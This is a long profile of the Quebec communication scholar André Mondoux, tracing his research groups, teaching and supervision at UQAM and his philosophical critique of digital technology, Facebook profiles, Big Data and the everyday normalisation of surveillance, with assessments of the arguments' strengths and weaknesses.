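# André Mondoux: career and work on digital technology and surveillance

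## Training, appointment, research groups and teaching

André Mondoux is a communication scholar at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), a French-language public university. He is a professor at its École des médias, the media school in the Faculty of Communication. On its *Projets en cours* page, UQAM calls the faculty the most important centre of teaching, research and creation in communication in Canada. Mondoux studies how technology shapes individuals and societies, and how surveillance becomes an ordinary part of life. He has written about the philosophy of technology, Big Data and political messages on Facebook, and much of his later work is co-authored.

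Big Data, or *mégadonnées* in Quebec French, means the mass collection and automated analysis of digital data, often to predict or influence behaviour. A company can learn little from one phone's location history about anyone except its owner, but with millions of these histories it can sort people into types and guess what each type will do next. Surveillance, in this field, means systematically gathering information about people to identify, sort or influence them, whether or not a person is watching a screen. Police forces do it, and so does an online shop that logs what its visitors look at.

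### Appointment and research interests

Mondoux was a professor at the École des médias by the end of 2012. That year Perraton, Kane and Dumais published *Mobilisation de l'objet technique dans la production de soi*, a collection on the part technical objects play in making people who they are. It includes a chapter by Mondoux on technique and individuation, the continuing process by which a person or a group becomes and remains what it is. A note at the back of the book gives his post and lists his research interests as the relations between technique and social reproduction, in particular individuation, identity and the *banalisation* of surveillance.

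"Social reproduction" here means the way a society maintains itself over time through its norms, institutions and inherited habits. The note describes Mondoux as studying how technology affects that process, with surveillance as one case. *Banalisation* is French for becoming commonplace. The term shifts attention from spectacular cases, such as secret services and leaked files, to everyday monitoring that people stop noticing.

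Mondoux's note gives no degree, thesis, earlier employment or date of appointment. This is a little unusual for the book, since several other contributors' notes include their training. Thierry Bardini's, for instance, lists an engineering degree in agronomy from Montpellier and a doctorate in sociology from Paris. Mondoux's note also doesn't specify his rank. It calls him *professeur*, which in Quebec covers every grade of professor, whereas Charles Perraton, one of the book's editors, is listed as *professeur titulaire*, or full professor.

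The bibliography in Perraton and colleagues lists two book chapters by Mondoux from 2009. One is on emancipation and alienation, with Facebook as its case. He wrote the other, on cultural diversity, with the sociologist Jean-Guy Lacroix. In 2011 he published *Histoire sociale des technologies numériques*, a social history of digital technologies from 1945 onwards, and two journal articles, one on digital identity and surveillance and the other on privacy and public space in online social networks. He was therefore writing about Facebook and surveillance well before the collaborative studies of the 2020s.

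The International Association for Media and Communication Research (IAMCR) held its 2015 conference at UQAM, and its *Local organising committee* page lists Mondoux as a member and a professor at the School of Media. He was supervising graduate research at the university in 2019. These later documents also do not state his degrees or when he joined UQAM.

### GRICIS, CRICIS and GRISQ

Three research groups come up around Mondoux's name, and his documented part differs from one to the next.

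GRICIS (Groupe de recherche interdisciplinaire sur l'information, la communication et la société) is the oldest of the groups. Lacroix and the communication scholar Gaëtan Tremblay founded it at UQAM in 1986 and directed it together until 2007. Éric George, of the École des médias, then led it until 2012. UQAM gave it research centre status around 2011, and the centre that succeeded it is called CRICIS.

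The clearest view of what GRICIS studied comes from a conference it organised in Montreal on 7 and 8 May 2012, partly to honour Tremblay, who was retiring. Kane and George edited the proceedings, *Où [en] est la critique en communication ?* (2013), which are about what had become of critical research in communication. Critical research in this sense examines power in media and technology: who controls them, who profits, and what a freer arrangement would require. The papers cover subjects as varied as the unpaid work of internet users, inequality in African technology policy, relations between armies and journalists, and the music in advertisements.

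Mondoux sat on the event's scientific committee, a group of about twenty academics who chose the papers. The editors thank its members for assessing all the proposals in under a week. His place on the committee does not show that he belonged to GRICIS, because the committee also had members from universities in Salamanca, Tunis and Brasília, and the list gives each person's university but no research group. Biographical notes identify several colleagues who presented papers as GRICIS researchers, but Mondoux has no paper in the proceedings and therefore no note.

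Mondoux had working ties with both founders. Lacroix was his co-author in 2009, and Tremblay edited the volume in which the Facebook chapter appeared the same year. Marc Ménard, with whom he later edited a book on Big Data, was the centre's administrative head at the time of the conference. These ties make his membership in GRICIS plausible but don't prove it, since colleagues in the same faculty commonly collaborate.

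The evidence for CRICIS is thinner still. The centre's website has a profile of one of Mondoux's co-authors, Laurence Grondin Robillard, a doctoral student and associate professor at the École des médias. According to the profile, *Laurence Grondin Robillard*, she belongs to both CRICIS and GRISQ, the Groupe de recherche sur l'information et la surveillance au quotidien, and coordinates communications for GRISQ. GRISQ's name translates as a research group on information and everyday surveillance, which closely matches the interests in Mondoux's 2012 note. Her listed interests give some idea of the work around the group. They are recommendation algorithms, the political effects of social media, and the technologies that companies use to accumulate data.

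The same profile lists two studies of political communication on Facebook, from 2022 and 2023, that she wrote with Mondoux, Ménard and Jonathan Bonneau. It doesn't list a position for Mondoux in GRISQ or CRICIS. He regularly collaborates with a GRISQ member on a subject within the group's field, but this doesn't establish that he has a role in the group.

### A doctoral seminar on Big Data

The people around these groups also taught together. In the winter of 2016, George ran a doctoral seminar on communication technologies and society. The course plan, *Technologies de communication et société* (George, 2016), lists Mondoux in the seventh week, on Wednesday 24 February, for a session on information technologies and Big Data with Ménard, Maude Bonenfant and Maxime Ouellet.

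The seminar served the joint doctorate in communication that UQAM runs with Concordia University and the Université de Montréal, and doctoral students at four French universities followed it by videoconference. It aimed to present the main schools of research on the social, political, economic and cultural sides of information technology, and then to examine their assumptions. Some sessions, including the one on Big Data, took place only in Montreal, without the video link.

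Two weeks before the Big Data session, the students had discussed determinism, the dispute over whether technology drives social change or society decides what technology becomes. The next week they took up critical perspectives on technology. Big Data followed as a current case on which to try out both discussions. Four teachers with rather different training taught the session, while most of the other sessions had one teacher. Bonenfant holds a doctorate in semiology, the study of signs, and works on online communities and video games. Ouellet has a doctorate in political studies and works on critical theory and political economy.

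The plan assigns no reading for that day and doesn't divide the session among the four, so it is unclear what Mondoux contributed. The line-up shows that by early 2016 Big Data was a shared subject among a small group of UQAM colleagues. Two of them, Mondoux and Ménard, edited the collection *Big Data et société*, which Gaby Hsab, a colleague at the university, lists in a curriculum vitae.

### A master's thesis on getting around the platforms

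Mondoux supervised Jimmy Proulx-Roy's master's thesis in communication, submitted at UQAM in October 2019. Proulx-Roy thanked him for his availability, his advice and his "real passion" for the subject. In the thesis, *Stratégie et tactique à l'ère des mégadonnées*, Proulx-Roy (2019) notes that the large platforms, above all those of Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft, draw as much information as they can from their users. Proulx-Roy asks what users can do if they dislike this but want to keep using the services.

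The thesis reviews two familiar ways to protect individuals' privacy, through habits they can adopt and through technical tools. Proulx-Roy then turns to Crypto.Québec, a non-profit organisation that explains computer security and privacy to the public, and asks whether such an organisation can get around the uses that the platforms prescribe, or turn them to other ends.

To answer this question, Proulx-Roy borrows a distinction from the French thinker Michel de Certeau. In de Certeau's sense, a strategy belongs to an actor with its own base from which to plan and manage others, such as a company or an army. People without such a base have only tactics. They act on ground that someone else controls, using whatever opportunities they find. Someone who keeps a Facebook account but blocks its trackers is acting tactically.

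The thesis also draws on Michel Foucault's account of power as a relation in which resistance is possible, and examines where users might escape that power. It takes from the sociologist Michel Freitag the idea of a "decisional-operational" society, held together more by the ongoing decisions of organisations than by political institutions and debate about common norms. On this reading, the platforms take over part of the work of ordering social life as well as selling a service.

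In the first chapter of the thesis, Proulx-Roy quotes a 2011 text by Mondoux that describes a "hyperindividualist" frame of mind, in which people claim to become who they are by and for themselves, free of any moral, disciplinary or ideological authority. Mondoux uses this idea to explain why information technologies became personal tools over about forty years, and why social media became places for self-expression. Proulx-Roy uses it to help explain why the platforms meet so little resistance, since people feel that they are expressing themselves freely on the services that collect their data.

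The material consists mainly of podcast episodes and media appearances over one year, made by Crypto.Québec or with its participation. Proulx-Roy coded these by theme and then applied critical discourse analysis, which examines how language supports or challenges power, in a version that the linguist Teun van Dijk developed for ideological discourse. The organisation's members said they mainly wanted to change the population's habits, through expert advice and services, and to influence future decisions, for example by encouraging new business models. They also complained that Quebec hardly debated these questions and that they had few resources.

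Proulx-Roy's answer to the research question is a qualified yes. Crypto.Québec can encourage users to get around the platforms, and its advice and services work as tactics in de Certeau's sense. The organisation also behaves strategically, because it uses the same advice to lead its audience towards a place of its own that suits its mission. But Proulx-Roy concludes that these practices must become institutionalised to bring significant and lasting change in online privacy, since careful individuals, even many of them, would not be enough.

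The evidence supports the first part of that answer better than the second. A year of podcasts and interviews can show what an organisation recommends and how it sees its opponents, but not whether listeners changed their settings or kept them changed a month later, which the study was not designed to measure. The claim about institutions rests mostly on the theory. It fits the interest in social reproduction that Mondoux had announced in his note seven years earlier, although the thesis and the argument are Proulx-Roy's.

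## From the philosophy of technology to surveillance

*Technique et individuation : la part du social*, Mondoux's chapter in the 2012 volume edited by Perraton and colleagues, had set out the theory behind that interest. The subtitle means "society's share". The volume came out of a conference on self-production at UQAM in October 2011. Mondoux fits that theme slightly awkwardly, because he asks why scholars had begun to talk so much about producing a self and so little about producing a society.

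Mondoux starts from some early philosophers of technology. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Kapp treated tools as extensions of human organs. He compared the railway to the circulatory system and the telegraph to the nerves. Peter Engelmeier, a little later, thought that engineers should lead the state. Both men saw technology as a force that acts on society. Mondoux thinks scholars now tend to see a tool as neutral until somebody uses it, and to ask more about what it does for individuals than about what it does to common life. To return to the older question of how technology acts on society, he writes "Technique" with a capital for what all techniques and technologies have in common, and with a small letter for any single one.

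### The trouble with starting from the user

Theories of use explain a technology mainly by how its users adopt and adapt it. Mondoux links them to Cultural Studies, a tradition of research on everyday culture, and to Michel de Certeau's *L'invention du quotidien*. He grants that they have clarified how people appropriate a tool, or make it their own. But he objects that they count a technology as a social fact only after an innovation has appeared, users have appropriated it, and their habits have settled. The person and the new tool therefore meet at what Mondoux calls a "degree zero", before society, as though earlier social relations had shaped neither the tool nor the person's reasons for wanting it.

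Mondoux connects this idea of the inventive user to neoliberalism, which for him puts the individual first and trusts the market to regulate itself. Like the self-made man, the inventive user is seen as shaping their surroundings alone, and this view leaves out ideology and political conflict.

Mondoux anticipates the objection that everybody in the field already accepts a "dialectic" between individual and society. He replies that scholars often use the word to acknowledge society without including it in their analysis. He wants to study individual and society together and over time, so that a study of a tool also covers the conditions under which a society keeps producing it.

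The charge is only partly fair. Mondoux discusses no particular study of use, and de Certeau is an odd example of a thinker who forgets society, since the tactics he describes (which Proulx-Roy later looked for at Crypto.Québec) take place in settings that someone more powerful controls. The comparison with the self-made man is also weaker than Mondoux suggests, because a researcher can begin with users as a matter of method without believing that society begins with them.

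Two years later, in *Médias sociaux, idéologie invisible et réel*, Ouellet, Mondoux and Ménard (2014) directed the objection at a more suitable claim. They quote a 2011 text in which Jauréguiberry and Proulx recommend thinking of society as "an ephemeral and random result of social practices". The objection is stronger here because the quoted text makes a claim about what society is.

### Heidegger, Simondon and Stiegler

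Mondoux first takes an account of the self from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. People arrive in a world with a past they did not choose, and they become someone by reaching towards possibilities, knowing that they will die. On this view, existing consists of producing oneself, a process that never ends and is very different from picking a lifestyle or an avatar for a self that is already finished. In a footnote, Mondoux wonders whether people now accept the *presentation* of self in place of its production, and whether this might be a sign of Technique's dominance.

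He also adopts Heidegger's account of technology as a form of knowledge, a way in which the world appears to people. To someone planning a dam, for instance, a river appears as a number of megawatts. Heidegger thought that modern technology makes the world in general appear this way, as energy and material to extract, transform, store and distribute. The danger is that people who believe they are the masters of neutral tools overlook this way of seeing and end up applying it to themselves. They too become something available for use, as the phrase "human resources" suggests.

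The account of this process comes from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. He begins with a system that is stable enough to last but still full of unresolved tensions. An individual emerges as a partial resolution of those tensions, together with a surrounding milieu. The milieu then brings new tensions, which must be resolved in turn. Simondon starts at an earlier stage than the Aristotelian view, in which an individual thing comes about when form meets matter, as when someone presses clay into a mould. He calls the relation between an individual and its milieu "transductive", meaning that the relation produces the terms it connects. Parenthood is a familiar example, since nobody is a parent before there is a child, and the relation keeps changing both of them for decades.

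Simondon saw this process in living things, in minds and in groups. Anxiety drives the last step, because a person alone cannot resolve the tensions of being a person and has to turn to a collective. Mondoux keeps three of his ideas about technology:

- Technical objects carry past human effort forward in time.
- This stored effort is a collective memory, and it helps to form individuals.
- People and techniques shape each other while pulling against each other. A community tries to fit techniques into its system of obligations, and new techniques keep forcing it to rearrange itself.

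Mondoux most closely follows Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher who explicitly built on both men. For Stiegler, humans are unfinished animals who must complete themselves with things outside their bodies. Tools preserve their makers' experience, so children inherit a past they never lived. Stiegler writes that technique "is memory", rather than an aid to it.

Stiegler develops the point from Edmund Husserl's analysis of consciousness. Someone listening to a tune retains the notes that have just passed, which is primary retention. Remembering the tune the next day is secondary retention. To these he adds tertiary retention, the memory that a society keeps in objects such as recordings, books and archives. It affects the other two, since a person who has played a recording fifty times hears the tune differently.

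Stiegler then describes two steps, which he calls a double "redoubling". A new technique first interrupts the habits and programmes people live by. People then respond by inventing a new way of life around it. If they do not, they only undergo the change, and individuation suffers.

Stiegler therefore argues that Heidegger leaves the individual too much alone with technology. Heidegger saw that people could lose themselves in it, but he never properly connected the "I" with a "we", so politics and domination hardly enter his account. Simondon included the collective but missed the possibility that those who control its memory might damage the process. Stiegler's own example is the cultural industries. Radio, cinema, television and the internet supply huge audiences with the same images and sounds, which companies choose according to what will sell. As people's pasts grow alike, they lose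 some of what made them singular.

That argument suits broadcast television better than social media feeds, which differ from person to person. Mondoux does not raise this difficulty, but his own version largely avoids it. He writes that every social order produces people who fit it, and that this is not in itself a loss of individuation. Individuation is lost when people mistake a technical system for reality itself and no longer see anything in it to interpret or dispute, which can happen even if they all watch different things.

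### A profile, read in two ways

Fanny Georges, whose work Denouel (2014) summarises, divides a Facebook profile into three layers: what the user enters, what the system reports about the user's activity (such as a notice that two people are now friends), and what the system counts, such as friends and groups.

A researcher with a theory of use would begin with the student, who chooses a photograph, leaves the religion box empty, joins a group about housing and finds that event invitations work well for calling a tenants' meeting. If enough other people do the same, the practice becomes established and the researcher can describe it as a social use of Facebook. Most of this concerns the first layer. It may all be true, and Mondoux doesn't have to deny it to make his argument.

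In Mondoux's account, the process starts before the student signs up, with a society whose members expect one another to say who they are, a company funded by advertising, and a form whose fields determine which facts about a person are worth stating. Once the profile exists, the second and third layers grow without the student writing anything. They are a memory outside the person, in Stiegler's sense, and the student keeps encountering it. If one post gets forty reactions and another gets two, the next week's post is a little more like the first. The student and the profile shape each other, which is Simondon's transductive relation. The platform also gains more data and one more reason for others to join. The student may still feel like the sole author of all this, a feeling Mondoux would call hyperindividualism.

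The second reading accounts for more of what is on the screen. But Georges also pays attention to what the platform makes possible, and Denouel stresses that Georges never assumes software determines its use. A careful study of use can therefore consider the tool's design without drawing on Heidegger. It would still need to explain why this society wants profiles, which is Mondoux's question. Mondoux has no measure of how strongly the counts affect the student, and finding out would require observing students.

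### Martino's objection

The chapter before Mondoux's in the book is by Luiz C. Martino, who writes on the philosophy of technique and communication media. In their introduction, Perraton and colleagues present the two as partners in a critique of technical reason. Like Mondoux, Martino complains about sociologists who are obsessed with showing that technique has no meaning beyond its social uses. But Mondoux's use of "Technique" with a capital T conflicts with nearly everything Martino recommends.

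Martino first defines technique as practical action that an individual human exerts on the world through an object. This includes driving a nail with a hammer but excludes meditation, which doesn't act through an object, and religious ritual, which may involve objects but doesn't aim at a practical effect. He argues that it makes no sense to discuss technique without action, and he thinks philosophers have done roughly that. Heidegger turned technique into an attitude towards the world, the French thinker Jacques Ellul into a system, and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas into an ideology. Once the word covers everything modern, it no longer identifies a class of things, and the discussion shifts to human destiny.

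Martino also thinks that philosophers have neglected the media. Most techniques mediate between people and nature, but communication media mediate between people and change how they picture the world. He counts these media among the "technologies of the symbolic", remarking that a dog can understand that a car moves but not what a thermometer does. Newspapers and their successors show people a society far too large to see in person, and people need that picture to act in it. His deeper disagreement with Mondoux is probably about symbolic mediations, the language, culture and institutions through which people give meaning to their common life. Mondoux fears that technique is hiding these mediations, while Martino holds that in a large society some techniques do part of the mediating.

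Parts of Mondoux's chapter are open to the objection. Following Heidegger, he writes about the "will" of Technique and its reign, and it is hard to say what observation would count against such statements.

Mondoux can reply that he proposes at the outset to treat technique as both instrumental and ontological, which keeps action in the account. People take the second of Stiegler's two steps deliberately. Even where Mondoux describes technique as overriding human choice, he writes that people use Technique in a way that renews its hold over them, in a particular period and under a particular ideology. Ouellet and colleagues later made this explicit. They refuse to choose between a sovereign user and a nearly autonomous technique, and they criticize Ellul for coming too close to the latter view.

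Martino's own chapter also supports Mondoux. Martino writes that printing let people in many trades pool and systematise what they knew, and that this knowledge then went into making new techniques. No single act of printing explains that result, so Mondoux could fairly answer that a definition based on one person's action is too narrow to cover the cumulative effects Martino describes.

This reply defends Mondoux's mechanism better than it defends his vocabulary. Researchers can check, platform by platform, whether stored traces of past actions shape later ones. The argument about surveillance does not depend on claims about what Technique as such wills, which researchers cannot check.

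### How self-expression becomes surveillance

That argument starts from the premise that if every "I" is equally free and answers to no authority, no "I" can legitimately govern the rest. Mondoux thinks power then persists in a technical form, as procedures that seem to regulate themselves and belong to nobody. Here he relies on Freitag's idea of a society that runs on operational decisions, which Proulx-Roy also took up. Mondoux and Lacroix had already called the result a "system-world" in 2009, meaning a social order that appears to be the world itself and so has no outside.

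Mondoux infers that such an order must integrate people through surveillance and control. This does not strictly follow, because an order without an outside could exist without anyone watching. His observations about digital tools support the claim better. These tools record their own operation. He traces the word "blog", from "weblog", back to the log of a computer's transactions. Facebook automatically told a user's contacts when that person joined a group, posted a comment or changed a profile. Friendship on such a service consists partly of disclosing in real time what one is saying and doing and, with GPS, where one is.

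This gives *banalisation* a precise sense. Nobody has to impose monitoring from outside, because users want others to see them and the service runs on the same traces that make monitoring possible. The footnote about presentation replacing production is also relevant, since a self that exists by being on display leaves a record almost by definition.

Users' posts also make money because advertisers attach their messages to them, so a post's circulation comes to matter more than its content. Short, real-time messages suit emotions and slogans better than discussion. Companies also use surveillance and profiling for marketing, a point for which Mondoux cites two of his own 2011 publications, the book *Histoire sociale des technologies numériques* and the article "Identité numérique et surveillance".

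The article appeared in an issue of *Les Cahiers du numérique* on digital identity. In the same issue, Noy's *Chronique du profil identitaire contingent* (2011) examined the profile that emerges when somebody searches the web for a person's name. People have such a profile whether or not they use the web. This is a difficulty for Mondoux's explanation, since a wish for self-expression cannot account for the profiles of people who never expressed themselves online. To explain those profiles, one would have to look at the organisations and acquaintances that publish the information, and at whoever is searching.

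Mondoux ends the 2012 chapter with a warning that people may become "the guardians of our own imprisonment". If a system passes for the world itself, its opponents look like a threat to reality rather than people with another political view. Mondoux sees a totalitarian temptation in this. He doesn't think the enclosure can ever be complete, because the system feeds on people's freedom and something will always escape it. He calls for historical work on neoliberalism and on the older liberal idea that individual liberty comes before social solidarity.

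Ouellet and colleagues carried the argument further, writing that the emancipation social media promise is an adaptation to the needs of capitalism and works partly through mutual surveillance, in which users watch one another. They want to bring technology back into ideological debate, because they contend that people can make it their own only when they can argue about it again. They also object to the fascination with data mining, which its admirers treat as a way to extract samples of reality directly, without interpretation. By then all three men belonged to GRISQ and CRICIS. The article's biographical notes describe Mondoux as a doctor of sociology, a co-founder of GRISQ and a researcher at CRICIS, so a group he had helped set up was now studying everyday surveillance.

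## Big Data as a way of governing

Mondoux, Ménard, Ouellet and Bonenfant, the four who taught the 2016 seminar session, wrote a series of joint texts on data mining. They published at least three texts together in 2015. Between 2010 and 2015 their research centre had a funded programme on the governance of communication systems, and one of the three teams that came out of it worked on Big Data and surveillance.

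Two later texts set out the argument most fully. "Big Data, gouvernementalité et industrialisation des médiations symboliques et politico-institutionnelles", by all four with Ménard as first author, appeared in *Métamorphoses des écrans* (Caccamo and Catoir-Brisson, 2016), an issue of the journal *Interfaces numériques* about screens that people no longer notice. "Cybernétique et contrôle social", by Ouellet, Mondoux and Ménard, appeared in *[Méta]morphoses numériques de la culture et des médias*, a special issue of the *Cahiers du CRICIS* edited by George and Hübner (2017). The 2017 paper is harsher in tone, but this probably doesn't mean that the group's views had hardened. It cites a web page last consulted in October 2014, so parts of it may well be older than the 2016 article.

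Ouellet, Mondoux and Ménard start from companies' promise to treat each customer as an individual. IBM, which sells Big Data services, told marketers that customers now expect this and no longer want to belong to a "segment". Such treatment seems to offer freedom from the standard products and tastes of mass consumption, but it requires a company to know a lot about each person and keep collecting more. The company can use the same knowledge to charge people different prices, for instance for plane tickets, according to their age, sex, income or ethnic origin. The authors call this a "paradoxical emancipation", because people submit to closer control while feeling that they have escaped it.

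### A digitally administered world

The 2017 paper describes a "digitally administered world", adapting the Frankfurt School's term "administered world" for a society run by technical and bureaucratic management. Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, two leading members of the school, had argued that industry produces culture much as it produces other goods. Ouellet, Mondoux and Ménard cite them in arguing that industry now also turns knowledge into a commodity. Knowledge that people once passed on by thinking about it and criticising it now circulates as data that mean nothing in themselves.

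The authors take most of their meaning of "administered" from other writers. They draw on American institutional economics, in the tradition of Thorstein Veblen, for the idea that modern production requires such large investments that firms cannot risk letting consumers decide what to make. Firms therefore plan demand as well as supply, through marketing and advertising. The authors also draw on a 1945 article by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who saw the market as a huge machine for passing information between buyers and sellers. They read this as cybernetics, the science of control through communication, applied to the economy. Hayek's followers say that free choices regulate the market, but the authors reply that large corporations have already shaped those choices.

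Big Data lets this planning reach individuals before they express a wish. The paper mentions an Amazon patent for starting a delivery before the customer pays, and a remark by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt that most people want Google to tell them what to do next. Both are evidence of ambition, but neither shows that the planning works.

To explain why this is a form of government as well as a way of selling, both texts use Freitag's history of how societies maintain themselves. In premodern societies, myth and shared custom told people how to live. Modern societies added political institutions, through which people make rules and decide how to make them. Shared meanings survived in laws, in a form that people could debate. In the third type, the "operational-decisional" society that Proulx-Roy also discussed, technical systems adjust people's conduct directly.

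This explains the article's long title, which refers to both symbolic mediations, such as language and culture, and politico-institutional ones, such as parliaments and courts. Ménard and colleagues borrow their definition of "industrialisation" from Tremblay and Lacroix, the founders of GRICIS, who use it to mean mass production with heavy investment, mechanised work and a division of labour that separates creators from what they make. Ménard and colleagues argue that machinery of this kind is taking over the work of forming a common picture of society and deciding what that society should aim for.

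### Following a Facebook user through the circuit

From Michel Foucault the article takes governmentality, a way of governing that steers people's conduct instead of commanding it. It quotes the definition of "algorithmic governmentality" by Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*: the automated collection and analysis of massive data in order to model, anticipate and influence possible behaviour in advance. Ménard and colleagues then ask four questions, which they draw from Foucault, at each stage of the data's journey:

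- Which rules decide what people can produce and circulate?
- Who gains power from those rules?
- What counts as true, so that decisions can rest on it?
- What kind of person accepts that truth and recognises themselves in it?

Facebook is the example they return to most often. Suppose that a woman joins it and announces that she is training for a half-marathon.

The first stage is production. The article attributes her post to the hyperindividualism Mondoux had described earlier, which leaves people to build their own identity. The interface turns everything she does into data, including things she never meant to report, and its fields limit what she can say about herself.

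To sell the material, Facebook also needs a right to use it. The authors quote its terms of use as they stood in December 2015, which gave the company a worldwide, royalty-free, transferable licence. The argument has a gap here, because the clause covers intellectual property that users publish, such as photographs and texts, but doesn't obviously cover the record of the woman's clicks, which is at least as useful for building a profile.

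The next steps are capture and storage. Software cleans the data, formats them and puts them in a database, and only the company can see everyone's data together. People call these stored data "raw", although the form and the database have already determined what is recorded. The authors think that people come to mistake raw data for reality itself. Their main evidence is a 2008 magazine essay by Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, who wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". The essay was provocative, and many people who work with data would probably disown it, so it is weak evidence of how a whole society understands truth.

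In the third stage, the company assembles the data into a profile. It can update the profile almost instantly, add data from brokers, and adapt it to suit different buyers. Some of the numbers, such as step counts, calories and Facebook's friend counter, also go back to the user on a kind of dashboard. These numbers look objective, and the woman produced them herself, so she may start to mistake the profile for who she is. The authors describe this as confusing *identification*, the categories a system assigns to someone, with *identity*. A target for next week then gives her a reason to produce more data.

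*L'individu hypermoderne face aux big data* defends a nearly opposite hypothesis about the effect of profiles, that people who repeatedly face a purely quantitative image of themselves keep their autonomy and their capacity for reflection. The 2016 article includes no observations of users that would help decide between the two hypotheses.

The fourth stage is prediction. Software looks for people who resemble the runner and matches her with offers they accepted. Facebook gains from its position between users and advertisers. Users attract advertisers, whose money pays for services that attract more users. It spent 2.67 billion dollars on research and development in 2014, or 21 per cent of its revenue, and no user can match that. The prediction may help bring about what it predicts. If the runner sees running shoes every day because similar people bought some, she is more likely to buy a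 pair, and the purchase confirms the model. For Ménard and colleagues, a future calculated this way leaves little room for individuation, which depends on the singular and the improbable.

Finally, an advertisement appears on the same screen where she made her announcement. It only has to prompt a click, and nobody orders her to buy anything. The authors compare the message to a stimulus that can set off a response without meaning much. Her click produces new data, which starts the circuit again.

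The article explains the commercial side of this circuit well, using company documents and research on marketing and network economics. Its account of the runner's mind is much weaker. Her click on a shoe advertisement might show that she has confused herself with her profile, or only that she needs new shoes. The article also first describes her as forever working on who she is, and later as reacting almost by reflex, which is hard to reconcile. Its claim that the company ends up knowing users and their future better than the users do comes close to repeating what the company would like advertisers to believe.

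### What happens to public debate

In a modern democracy, people can compare how things are with how the law says they should be, and argue about the difference. Both texts quote the French jurist Alain Supiot on a shift in which the norm comes from measuring the facts instead of standing above them. Ouellet, Mondoux and Ménard conclude that if measured behaviour supplies the norm, there is no difference left to argue about, and the only remaining political question is how to manage people most efficiently.

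Their example is plane tickets. If a parliament regulates fares, everyone can read the rule and campaign against it, but if an algorithm sets a fare for each passenger, each sees only one price and may not know that they have a shared grievance. Ménard and colleagues add that personalised services make society look like a mosaic of communities of interest, with each person living in a society tailored to them. Only the total mass of data offers a picture of the whole, and no citizen can take that in.

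This is why the 2017 paper considers the threat to public life more serious than the threat to privacy. Edward Snowden's revelations about the US National Security Agency had drawn attention to state spying. The authors think the greater danger is that market value imposes its logic on every part of life, which they call "totalitarian". They also claim that the agency's methods for identifying possible terrorists grew out of work at IBM in the 1990s, when mathematicians analysed product barcodes to predict what shoppers would buy. They give no source for this claimed link between state and commercial surveillance.

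They go too far when they write that algorithmic governmentality marks the end of politics. Their source for discriminatory pricing is an article in *Le Devoir*, a Montreal daily, so the practice had already reached public debate. The data circuit also depends on property rights and contracts, which courts enforce and legislatures can change. They could reply that each of Freitag's types of society keeps parts of the earlier one, as modern law kept older shared meanings. That reply is reasonable, but it supports the more modest claim that political institutions now have a powerful rival.

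### Rouvroy's account

Antoinette Rouvroy, a doctor of law and researcher at the University of Namur in Belgium, developed the idea of algorithmic governmentality on which both texts rely. In the interview *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l’art de ne pas changer le monde*, Rouvroy (2016) explains that she came to it from work on genetic testing and its consequences for jobs and insurance. Discussion of the internet at the time centred on personal data protection, which she felt missed the central problem. She wanted to turn attention to collective questions, such as what happens to norms and obedience. The UQAM authors agree and base their argument about public life on this view.

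Rouvroy differs from Ménard and colleagues over how much is changing. She says that algorithms change how people represent the world, not the world itself, or rather that they seem to spare people the trouble of representing it. She sees the enthusiasm for data as a symptom of a "crisis of representation", in which people distrust every account of reality as biased. Ménard and colleagues trace this phrase to a published debate between Stiegler and Rouvroy, and reinterpret the crisis as a transition from one way of reproducing society to another. They see algorithms as part of a new order, whereas Rouvroy thinks algorithms mostly preserve the existing one and its injustices.

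Rouvroy's version is much easier to test than the claim that a society has moved into Freitag's third type. If men hold most of the well-paid jobs, a hiring system that learns from past data will favour men and make the result look objective. In Boston, a city app used residents' phones to detect potholes. Poorer neighbourhoods had fewer smartphones and so, according to Rouvroy, got fewer repairs, which anyone with the city's records could check.

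### The book *Big Data et société*

Mondoux and Ménard (2018) put the argument in a wider context in *Big Data et société : industrialisation des médiations symboliques*, the first collective book from GRISQ. According to the publisher, society is largely missing from the promises of the data economy, such as smart cities and creativity freed from discipline and ideology. The book treats Big Data as both a product of society and something that acts on it. Its thirteen chapters run to 352 pages and are intended for students and researchers in communication.

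The first part is about political economy. Jodi Dean, an American political theorist, opens it with a chapter on accumulation and enclosure, and other chapters deal with automation, smart cities and data havens. The second part is about how Big Data produces meaning. The third is about subjection and cultural representations, with topics including self-tracking at work and documentary film.

Mondoux wrote two chapters, the third with Ménard and the eighth alone. The third is about commercial circuits and social acceleration. The 2016 article had already touched on acceleration, connecting the constant updating of profiles with the sociologist Hartmut Rosa's idea that social time is speeding up. The eighth is about the internet of things, the everyday objects that exchange data over a network. Its subtitle includes the phrase "epistemology of a democracy without society", which recalls his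 2012 complaint about scholars who leave society out.

The book's note on Mondoux lists the *banalisation* of surveillance among his interests, as the 2012 note did. It adds the role of Big Data in individuation and the problems of knowledge raised by the industrialisation of symbolic mediations.

In *Logique algorithmique et reproduction sociétale*, the introduction to a later issue of the journal *tic&société*, Ouellet names the book first among the critical works that the issue follows. This shows that the book remained a reference for the group, but it is little evidence of how others received it, since Ouellet had written one of the book's chapters.

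### Castagnino and the study of actual practices

Castagnino (2018) raised a problem relevant to the book in *Critique des surveillances studies*, published the same year. He criticizes surveillance studies, a mostly English-language field that took shape around the journal *Surveillance & Society* from 2002, and is not replying to Mondoux. He distinguishes research that looks at surveillance from above, as a global political and social phenomenon, from research that starts with what particular people do. Studies of the second kind have found, for instance, that camera operators' suspicions depend more on the race, class or gender they attribute to people than on how those people behave.

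Castagnino objects that the field almost always treats surveillance as dangerous in itself, which he calls a "negative ontology". Researchers who start from this assumption will conclude that surveillance threatens freedom, whatever they study. He also cites observers who think thin evidence leads scholars to make power look more rational than it is. He suggests treating surveillance first as a normal social activity, in Émile Durkheim's sense, and then as an effect of rationalisation, in Max Weber's. Critics could then distinguish forms of surveillance and say what is wrong with a particular one.

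The joint texts on Big Data clearly look at surveillance from above, but the charge of a negative ontology fits them only in part. Ouellet, Mondoux and Ménard quote Freitag's view that every society needs some social control, because people who live together must agree at least a little on what is good and just. They oppose control that nobody has debated, which gives them a way to tell better forms of control from worse ones, though they don't use it much. A bank that looks for stolen cards and a shop that sets prices by ethnic origin both analyse personal data, and the texts offer little help in judging them differently.

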